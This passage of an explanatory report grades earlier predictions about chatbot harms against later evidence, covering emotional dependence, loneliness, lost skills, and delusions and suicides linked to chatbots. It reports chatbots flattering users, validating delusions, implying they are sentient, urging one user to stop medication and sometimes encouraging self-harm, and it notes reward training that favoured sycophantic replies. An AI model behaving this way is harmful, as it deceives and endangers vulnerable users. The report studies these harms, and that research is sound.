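The trial randomised how human the chatbot sounded. People who typed to ChatGPT disclosed more and had more emotional conversations than people who spoke with it. After adjusting for time spent, they were also lonelier and more dependent. Weidinger and colleagues would have expected speaking to produce more attachment, because it is the more human way to converse. Fang and colleagues suggest that text lets users imagine whatever voice and personality suits them. The advantage of voice faded among heavy users, for whom the neutral voice led to less socialising and more compulsive use than text.

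Users' beliefs about the chatbot fit the warning better. Those who saw it as a friend, or who thought it shared their feelings, ended up more dependent. Anthropomorphism may therefore depend more on the user than on the design. The comparison of voices is also limited because all nine groups talked to a fluent model. The trial compared degrees of human-likeness and did not include a stilted, machine-like chatbot of the kind used in earlier experiments.

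Disclosure is less strongly linked to dependence than the warnings implied. People assigned to have personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they became less emotionally dependent. Answering a daily prompt about gratitude differs from confiding in a chatbot unprompted, so this result doesn't settle the matter. Norwegian researchers who interviewed 25 Replika users over time did find that trust and disclosure grew together, according to *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*.

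A larger study suggests a different order, in which heavy use leads people to confide more than confiding leads to heavy use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start later disclosed more to it and used it more for companionship, but those who disclosed a lot at the start did not later use it more intensively.

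Trust had the strongest link to emotional dependence of all the perceptions that Fang and colleagues measured. But they measured trust only at the end of the trial, and people may trust a chatbot because they have come to depend on it.

### From a small percentage to a number of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to the definition of emotional reliance used here.

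Platformer, a technology newsletter, did the obvious sum. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people.

This multiplication takes the 0.15 per cent at face value. OpenAI warns that attachment is so rare that its detection system will flag some healthy users, much as a test for a rare disease flags many healthy patients. If the published share is simply the share of users flagged, then

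F = s × a + e × (1 − a)

where F is the share flagged, a is the share truly attached, s is the proportion of attached users whom the system catches, and e is the proportion of other users whom it flags by mistake. OpenAI hasn't published s or e, so the values here are invented. Suppose the system catches 80 per cent of attached users and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Then a = (0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or about 0.063 per cent, which is 500,000 people. If the system made no false alarms but still missed a fifth of the attached users, the answer would be 1.5 million. An error rate that sounds negligible changes the estimate by a factor of three.

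The figure covers one week, so more people would qualify at some point in a year. It also covers only ChatGPT, not the companion apps whose users seem most likely to become attached. The same share of the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026 would be 1.8 million people, but the share has probably changed. OpenAI says it retrained the model to encourage contact with other people and cut undesirable replies on emotional reliance by about 80 per cent.

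Other researchers report much higher percentages because they count milder cases and question different people. The scoping review cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users that measured dependence with the researchers' own questionnaire and found light to moderate dependence in 76 per cent. *Impact of media dependence*, a Chinese survey, put average dependence among 428 Replika users at 3.3 out of 5, yet concluded that most balanced virtual and real contact reasonably well. Neither result can be compared with OpenAI's percentage.

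Some psychologists doubt whether even strong cases count as dependence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with them, but found that the studies do not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. This does not settle whether individuals were harmed, because a person can neglect friends for a chatbot without meeting the criteria for an addiction.

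### Teenagers and the age limits

Teenagers have taken up AI companions faster than the early writers expected anyone to. Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey from 2025 in which roughly three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The survey measured use, and a teenager who talks to a companion twice a month is hardly dependent on it.

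A second survey comes closer to the example that Weidinger and colleagues gave of an anxious user asking a chatbot for therapy. In late 2025, 19.2 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental-health advice, and 63.3 per cent of those had told no one. *ai chatbots and teens’ mental health* (Moen, 2026), a page from the maker of a mental-health app, takes these figures from JAMA Pediatrics. Together, they imply that about one in eight of the whole age group had sought such advice in secret. The secrecy fits the argument that a chatbot removes the fear of being judged. The survey can't show whether the advice helped or displaced a conversation with a parent.

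In September 2025 the FTC, whose lawyer had written about engineered trust two years before, ordered several companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. The following month Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, after families had sued it over teenagers' suicides. California and New York also passed laws on companion chatbots. California's is much milder than Character.AI's age limit. It requires that every three hours companies remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. All of these measures responded to reported harm, so they came too late to explain why any predicted harm failed to appear before late 2025.

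### Do lonely people seek out chatbots, or do chatbots make people lonely?

Some experimental evidence favors companion chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas also co-wrote, measured people's loneliness before and after they talked with a companion chatbot. These conversations reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person did, and more than watching online videos. The effect also appeared in a seven-day study.

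The benefit looks smaller in longer or tougher comparisons. Li, Folk and colleagues had first-year university students text either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen stranger. The University of British Columbia's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, reports that the stranger eased loneliness more, although the chatbot did ease negative mood. Students responded in kind more often with a person, and the researchers suspect that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for somebody else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence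 against the idea that companions are uniquely addictive.

Surveys of existing users mostly look worse for chatbots, but lonely people seek chatbots out. The same review reports that 90 per cent of students who used a companion chatbot counted as lonely, against 53 per cent of comparable students. A gap that size could exist even if the chatbot had no effect or helped a little, because students who were very lonely to begin with could improve and still be lonelier than other students.

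To test whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots, Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. When people's social use of chatbots rose, their emotional isolation tended to rise afterwards, but that result depends on a single survey question. With a broader and steadier measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore firmer than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. Dunn, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, rightly calls the link from chatbot use to later isolation the more surprising and important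 finding, but it needs repeating with a better measure.

Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who kept up intensive use over the year had lower wellbeing, and that less time with people in person explained most of the link. This is the displacement that the definition of emotional reliance requires, but the effect is very small. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity (roughly the top sixth of users) would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing through spending less time with people. The researchers also measured current chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so a person who lost friends before turning to Character.AI would look the same in the data as one who lost them afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not return for the follow-up. Many users do quit, since 108 of the 439 who returned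 had stopped using the service.

The effects may differ between groups. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human contacts. Among the users, however, the more dependent ones were lonelier. By contrast, a Stanford study linked seeking emotional support from companions to lower wellbeing among people with small social networks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Surveys taken at one moment can't reconcile these results.

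Companies' design choices may also contribute to dependence. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that unlock new abilities for frequent users, and others that seem needy and rely on the user to come back every day. These designs are the clearest support for Atleson's suspicion that firms would engineer trust. They also help explain how an app could be hard to leave without being very human-like.

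### Learning and the loss of skills

OpenAI warned that people who relied too heavily on chatbots could miss mistakes and that their skills could suffer. Evidence from court filings and scientific papers bears out the first part. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance to exclude cases where a system errs but nobody relied on it too heavily. A lawyer who files a chatbot's precedent without looking it up clearly meets that definition. Testing the second part requires experiments that take the chatbot away and measure what people can still do.

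Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment in a Turkish high school, described in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with their textbooks and notes, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answer. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better than those without one, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent better. Then everyone sat an exam without help. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without one, apparently because they had been asking it for answers. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had used textbooks.

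Adults can also learn less when they work with an AI assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

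There is also good evidence that chatbots can help students learn. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in a well-run class and another at home with an AI tutor that led them through problems one step at a time. They report that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. Together, these experiments suggest that learning suffers when the chatbot does the part of the work that teaches the skill. The same underlying model can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on how people use it.

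All three experiments tested people who were learning something new. It is harder to show that experienced people lose skills they already have, and the best-known evidence comes from a different kind of AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the software, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent of the time after. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop.

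Losing a skill does little harm when a tool can reliably replace it. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. But chatbots invent some of their citations, and checking their work takes the same skills that using them makes people less likely to practise. The two problems OpenAI worried about reinforce each other in this way, although the experiments haven't followed anyone long enough to measure the effect.

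### The marks

| Claim | Kind | Mechanism | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021: human-like chatbots will draw people into misplaced trust, including for therapy | Right | Partly right | None given | None given |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021: companies may use private disclosures to build addictive applications | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell | None given | None given |
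| Atleson, 2023: companies will exploit unearned trust to steer users | Partly right | Partly right | None given | None given |
| OpenAI, 2023: dependency may hinder new skills or erode old ones | Partly right | Right | None given | None given |
| The optimists: companion chatbots will make people less lonely | Partly right | Cannot yet tell | None given | None given |

Weidinger and colleagues described people seeking therapy from chatbots and forming misplaced attachments to them before chatbots were good enough for either to be common. They lose half a mark for mechanism because making a chatbot sound more human did not reliably make people more dependent, and because people seem to disclose private information after they become heavy users. Their remark about addictive applications can't be marked yet. Some companion chatbots seem designed to bring people back, but nobody has shown that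 companies use private disclosures to do this, and psychologists still dispute whether the result is an addiction.

Atleson had less to foresee, since Replika's users had already shown in public how much power a company could have over them. He was right that firms would design for attachment. There is much less evidence for his larger fear, that they would use that attachment to push people into bad decisions about money or housing.

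OpenAI gets full marks for mechanism because students who let a chatbot do the work learned less. It gets a lower mark for kind of harm because it also predicted that people would lose skills they already had, and the best evidence for that concerns software for spotting growths in the bowel, not chatbots.

The optimists were right that talking to a companion chatbot can make a lonely person feel better that day, but the benefit is hard to find over three weeks or a year. In the strongest trial comparing a chatbot with a human alternative, contact with a stranger by phone helped more.

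## Did anyone foresee chatbot-linked delusions and suicides?

Emotional reliance tends to harm people gradually, as they drift away from friends and family, but two writers predicted something worse. Gary Marcus forecast a death that people would publicly link to a chatbot. Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots would feed delusions (fixed false beliefs that resist contrary evidence) in people prone to psychosis (a loss of touch with reality). Cases of both kinds have since come to light. Neither explained why a chatbot would go along with a false belief, though language model researchers had already described the reason.

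### The first death tied to a chatbot

Marcus wrote his prediction in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and WIRED published it that December among its predictions for 2023. In *A few dark words about chatbots and death*, he later described it as a forecast that the first chatbot-related death would come in 2023, perhaps by suicide. He also expected the cause to be hard to establish.

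In spring 2023 a Belgian widow blamed a chatbot for her husband's suicide, and Marcus described the case in an essay that April. The man had talked intensively for six weeks with the chatbot, which was called Eliza. It ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model, and was unrelated to ChatGPT or to Weizenbaum's 1960s program. The conversations turned mystical, and the man came to hope that Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity. His widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and a mental-health professional involved in the case also thought it was partly responsible. Marcus accepted that the man was already vulnerable and that nobody could be sure what part the chatbot had played.

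Marcus's forecast was arguably an easy one, but he deserves some credit for expecting such a case so soon, because ChatGPT did not exist when he wrote and few people confided in chatbots. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. At the worldwide rate of roughly 9 suicides a year per 100,000 people, about 9,000 of any 100 million people would die by suicide within a year, whatever software they used, and some of them would have talked to a chatbot beforehand. The uncertain part was whether a family would notice the conversations and blame them, and whether newspapers would report it.

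Two American cases then drew far more attention. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, had used ChatGPT. Both died by suicide, and their families sued. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Marcus later counted at least eight wrongful-death suits against the company.

According to MPR News (2026), families claim in such lawsuits that chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. These are allegations, so the number of lawsuits doesn't measure how many deaths chatbots caused. It also leaves out suspected cases in which families didn't sue. The journalist Reiley and her husband, for example, decided not to sue after their daughter's death, and she has campaigned for the industry to change instead.

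### Østergaard's editorial

Østergaard published his warning in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023, when there were no verified cases. Dolan (2025) summarises his main argument in *ChatGPT psychosis?*. A chatbot seems alive, but its user knows it is a machine, and Østergaard thought this "cognitive dissonance", the strain of holding two conflicting beliefs, could set off psychosis in people already disposed to it. *The Parallel Consultation* also recounts his second reason, that few people understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoid explanations.

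He made up examples of delusions a psychiatrist might encounter. One imagined patient has a persecutory delusion that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. Another has a grandiose delusion, an exaggerated belief in one's own importance, and thinks a climate plan devised with ChatGPT will save the planet. He advised clinicians to get to know the technology so that they would recognise such symptoms.

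Other warnings from that year were less precise. Two researchers quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will AI make us crazy?* (2023) feared that AI tools could worsen the harm social media does to the mental health of susceptible people. They gave the example of a chatbot that recommends a video in which avatars of friends and family endorse an unhealthy diet. Their warning concerned targeted persuasion and would not have helped a psychiatrist recognise a patient's delusion.

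After his editorial appeared, Østergaard began receiving emails from chatbot users, their relatives and journalists describing very long sessions in which an unusual idea became a conviction. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025) marked the shift from speculation to reported cases. In one widely reported case, Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. It allegedly told him that he was one of a group of souls sent to wake others from a false world, and encouraged him to stop taking his medication. He spent up to 16 hours a day on these conversations before he realised that something was wrong.

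Readers opened the 2023 editorial about 100 times a month until May 2025 and more than 1,300 times in June. The increase is evidence of publicity, since news coverage grew at the same time. Østergaard asked for better evidence: clinical reports verified by doctors, interviews with the people affected, and experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees with users. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes the field at that point as having more and more anecdotes but too little evidence.

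### Why a chatbot agrees

The missing part of the explanation was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) credits the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra with first identifying the problem in 2021, and Perez and colleagues with studying it systematically the following year. They generated many test questions automatically and, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found that larger models more often repeated the answer the user seemed to prefer.

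In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues traced much of chatbots' sycophancy to the human rankings of replies that companies use in training. They found that people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched their own views. People and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. All five AI assistants the researchers tested were sycophantic across four kinds of writing task.

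Sycophancy was documented before 2023 and its main cause by the end of that year, but nobody seems to have connected it with delusions until the cases appeared. The researchers who measured it were thinking about accuracy, for instance a model that repeats a user's mistake. Østergaard came close in a 2023 editorial, which, according to Dolan's summary, described a chatbot that obligingly confirms far-fetched ideas. But Østergaard only linked this to the research on sycophancy, and to the way companies reward models for pleasing people, in 2025.

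He also compared it with Bayesian accounts of psychosis, in which people give too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it. Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence, here a compliment, should move someone:

new odds = old odds × P(praise if the idea is good) / P(praise if the idea is bad)

In an invented example, a man thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that his theory of physics is a breakthrough, or odds of 1 to 19. A knowledgeable friend praises 80 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones, so the friend's praise should multiply his odds by four and raise his confidence to 17 per cent. A sycophantic chatbot praises 99 per cent of good ideas and 95 per cent of bad ones, so its praise should multiply the odds by only 1.04. After five compliments from the chatbot, he should be about 6 per cent sure, but if he gives each one the same weight as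 his friend's praise, he ends up 98 per cent sure.

The man in the example underestimates how easily the chatbot gives praise, and it has been trained to write in a way that hides this. His reasoning is otherwise mostly reasonable. The example also assumes that he counts each compliment as new evidence, though a more cautious person would discount the repeats.

### Long conversations

A language model writes each reply by continuing a text that usually includes the earlier messages in the chat. After a few hundred messages about a secret mission, the most likely continuation is more about the mission. The user's beliefs therefore shape the replies, which in turn shape those beliefs. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Echo Chamber of One* that this two-way amplification distinguishes chatbots from social media, where the feed mostly runs in one direction. They add that chatbots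 have become more human-like, which makes people trust them more.

The tests they cite support the half of the loop that concerns the model. In one, models tended to give up their position within a few exchanges when a simulated user kept pressing. In another, researchers acted out conversations based on press reports of delusions. Every model reinforced the delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered help in only about 40 per cent of the turns that called for it. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

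There was a hint of this in early 2023, in a journalist's much-discussed session with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that the disturbing material came late in that conversation. Clinicians now describe a similar pattern in people, who usually drift towards a delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks rather than reaching it at a single tipping point. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current models the conversation histories of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still behaved in ways characteristic of such spirals.

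### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that the model's memory of past chats sometimes made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

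OpenAI's standard tests of the new version went well, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the new version anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The sycophancy was plain by Sunday 27 April, and the company restored the previous version over the next two days. Sharma and colleagues had published their warning about human approval 18 months earlier.

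The ChatGPT update does not account for the wave of cases, because some of them began before it. Rolling Stone had collected stories of people whose relatives believed they had "awakened" ChatGPT, and according to TechYes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, some of these went back to before the update. Lawdragon's *The attorney who's been ahead of big tech for decades* (2026), a profile of a lawyer who sues technology companies, notes that the rollback came less than three weeks after Adam Raine's death, but he died on 11 April, nearly two weeks before the update. If sycophancy did the harm, it was mostly the ordinary, milder kind that millions of people had been getting for months.

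Public pressure grew over the rest of the year. Forty-two American state attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies in December 2025 to demand protection from "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

### Patients, chat logs and survey reports

Østergaard's own group produced the first systematic evidence from patients. They searched the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients in central Denmark for notes that mentioned "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmed their mental health, most often by worsening their delusions or making them more firmly held. Others had suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or mania.

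Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about 0.07 per cent. That is probably too low, because a case counted only if staff learned of the chatbot use and recorded it. Østergaard speaks of the tip of the iceberg in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also accepts that such notes have risen partly because staff have become more alert to the subject. Some patients appeared to use chatbots helpfully, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The records cannot show how those patients would have fared without a chatbot. The group that judged which notes pointed to harm was also testing its own leader's prediction.

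In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The team defined 28 kinds of behaviour and had a language model label every message for them. They checked a sample of 560 labels by hand, and the model agreed with the majority of human reviewers 78 per cent of the time.

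The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2 per cent it implied that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

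These logs are the best record of what happens during a spiral, but they have no comparison group. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all the remaining logs show some sign of it because of how they were selected. Their count of sycophancy also includes messages that summarise what the user has just said (36.3 per cent of the total), which good therapists also do. Without logs from ordinary users, nobody can tell how much higher than normal the 70 per cent figure is.

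The largest collection of cases comes from a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that AI has harmed them. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports from August 2025 to February 2026 in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. People wrote 95 of them about themselves and 90 about a relative, partner or friend. Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 reports (55 per cent) described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Fifty-eight people had grandiose beliefs and 35 had persecutory ones. The most common theme, that the AI was conscious, appeared in 47 reports. Four of the reports about other people described a death by suicide.

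In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That period starts with the GPT-4o update, and ChatGPT also gained memory across conversations in April. But the number of users was growing too, and the form only opened in August, when recent events were fresh in people's minds.

Morrin and colleagues call their findings a preliminary signal. Nobody verified the reports, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions. The Human Line Project also supplied some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, so the same people may appear in both studies. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had found its cases separately.

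### How ChatGPT responded to psychotic messages

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in JAMA Psychiatry in 2026, avoided volunteer bias by using scripted messages. Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages expressing symptoms such as paranoia or grandiosity, and 79 matching ordinary messages. In late August 2025 they sent every message once to each of three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated the 474 replies as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate.

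With the free version, the odds of a reply being rated less appropriate were about 26 times higher for a psychotic message than for an ordinary one. With the paid GPT-5, they were about 8.5 times higher. Headlines reported the first figure as "26 times more likely", which misreads an odds ratio. If 10 per cent of replies to ordinary messages fell short, the odds would be 1 to 9. Odds 26 times higher would be 26 to 9, or a probability of 74 per cent, so poor replies would be about seven times as common, which is still a bad result.

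Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*) that GPT-5 did statistically no better than GPT-4o. He also thought the test might understate the problem, because it used single messages and chatbots tend to get worse in long conversations. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* highlights the free version's weaker results because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor.

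OpenAI changed GPT-5 in October 2025, after Shen and colleagues had tested it. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI scored the new version as behaving as intended 92 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the August version. The August score is consistent with what Shen and colleagues found. But the 92 per cent score comes from the company's own automated grader, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about what makes a good reply.

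### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI published its only estimates of how many users are affected at the same time. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people

and 1.2 million people. As with emotional attachment, some of the people flagged will be healthy, and OpenAI warned that the figures could change as its methods improve.

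Neither number counts people whom a chatbot harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300. If ChatGPT's users resembled the rest of the world, 800 million of them would include more than 2.5 million people with schizophrenia, nearly five times the number OpenAI flagged. The comparison doesn't show that chatbots are harmless, because many people with schizophrenia would not mention their symptoms to a chatbot in any given week. OpenAI would have to follow the same users over time to learn anything about cause, checking whether signs of psychosis appear more often after heavy use.

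The estimates show that hundreds of thousands of people who may be in a mental-health crisis talk to ChatGPT every week, so even a small share of bad replies will reach many of them.

### Was "prone to psychosis" too narrow?

Østergaard limited his prediction to people prone to psychosis. In the survey that Morrin and colleagues analysed, only 11 of the 185 reports, or 5.9 per cent, mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder. That seems to suggest that chatbots can drive previously healthy people into delusions. The form for relatives and friends never asked about earlier diagnoses, though, which makes a large difference:

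| Earlier diagnosis mentioned | About themselves (95) | About someone else (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Any psychiatric disorder | 52 (55%) | 8 (9%) |
| A psychotic disorder | 8 (8%) | 3 (3%) |

The first column is the better guide. In it, about one in twelve of the people who reported harm had a history of psychosis, but more than half had some psychiatric diagnosis. These figures still include people without delusions.

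The lack of a diagnosis also doesn't show that a person wasn't prone to psychosis, since everyone who develops it has a first episode. Psychiatrists often explain the illness as a vulnerability that stress brings out. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists ways chatbots might add to that stress, including withdrawal from other people and lost sleep, since a chatbot is available all night. On this view, Østergaard's phrase covers many people who had never seen a psychiatrist. But the claim then becomes hard to refute, because anyone who develops a delusion would count as having been prone to it.

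One experiment supports the narrower reading. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts and had them talk with three AI models for 34 turns. Language associated with delusions increased in simulated users based on people who had often posted about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, and stayed level or declined in the others. But a language model played each simulated user based on five posts, and Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims.

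A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *Why you're more likely to develop AI psychosis* takes the opposite view. The clinical danger is greatest for people who already have delusions or a predisposition to them, the researcher says, but it is a mistake to assume that everyone else is safe. A chatbot that tells people how kind they are can distort anyone's view of themselves a little. That seems right about flattery, but it is a much weaker claim than that anyone could become psychotic.

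The phrase was therefore too narrow as practical advice. A company that in 2023 had protected only people with diagnosed psychosis would have missed about nine in ten of those who later wrote to the Human Line Project about themselves. Nobody assessed these people before they fell ill, so it is unknown whether the phrase was also too narrow as a psychiatric claim.

### The case against causation

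The psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) doubt that the danger is new. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, they point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. A 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. On this argument, a person who would have believed in 1995 that the television was sending messages now believes it of ChatGPT, and the chatbot gives the illness its theme but does not cause it. Even so, Carlbring and Andersson accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking.

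A reader of Marcus's essay on the Belgian case made a similar point about suicide. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* allegedly set off a wave of suicides after its publication in 1774, and the reader asked what a chatbot does that a novel does not. The best answer is that a novel's text stays the same whatever state its reader is in, whereas a chatbot replies to what a particular person has just said, at any hour and for as long as they like. This makes it easier to see how a chatbot could do harm, but it doesn't show how often chatbots have done so.

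Heavy chatbot use could also be an early symptom of illness rather than its cause. A person entering a manic episode sleeps little, has grand ideas and wants to talk about them for hours, and a chatbot will keep replying after a human listener would tire. Similarly, romantic messages have been found to come before longer conversations, but people who are already absorbed might both write such messages and stay longer. Some cases also have another obvious trigger. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who had taken drugs and then used a chatbot to make sense of the experience. The chatbot recast his symptoms as a spiritual awakening.

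Self-selection affects nearly all the evidence. People contact a support group because they already believe that a chatbot harmed them, and lawyers take cases where that looks plausible. Much of the academic literature reports no cases. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in the scoping review, six were conceptual and one tested models on written scenarios. The review concludes, much like *The Parallel Consultation*, that the evidence is good enough to suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

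There are some reasons to think that chatbots do more than supply the theme of a delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues show that the reported cases look different from ordinary psychosis, with many delusions but few hallucinations and little disordered thinking. In the logs, the chatbot also adds to the user's belief. Au Yeung and colleagues compare this with folie à deux, a rare condition in which two people who are close to each other share a delusion. They do not claim that chatbots cause the delusions, and they are undecided about whether the pattern deserves its own diagnosis.

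Chatbots have probably strengthened delusions that were already forming in some people, since this claim relies only on what the logs show directly. They may also have started delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, but this is less certain. The evidence on suicide is weaker still, because it comes from individual cases and lawsuits. The two most useful studies would be the experiment Østergaard proposed and a records study comparing new cases of psychosis among heavy users and similar non-users.

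### The marks

| Claim | Kind | Mechanism | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: the first death tied to a chatbot will come in 2023 | Right | Cannot yet tell | None given | Right |
| Marcus, April 2023: more such incidents will follow, perhaps hundreds or thousands | Right | Cannot yet tell | Cannot yet tell | None given |
| Østergaard, 2023: chatbots may generate delusions in people prone to psychosis | Right | Partly right | None given | None given |

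Marcus gets full marks for kind and timing if his prediction is read as a death that people would publicly tie to a chatbot. If it is read more strictly, as a death that a chatbot caused, both marks change to "cannot yet tell". The first reading is fairer because he said in advance that the cause would be hard to establish. He expected harm because chatbots give incompetent advice and people overestimate how much chatbots understand. That may be what happened in Belgium, but nobody can show it.

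His larger forecast has no deadline. The known lawsuits and the four deaths in the survey add up to far fewer than hundreds, but lawsuits and support groups capture only some of the cases. Judged only by documented deaths, his forecast has been too high so far.

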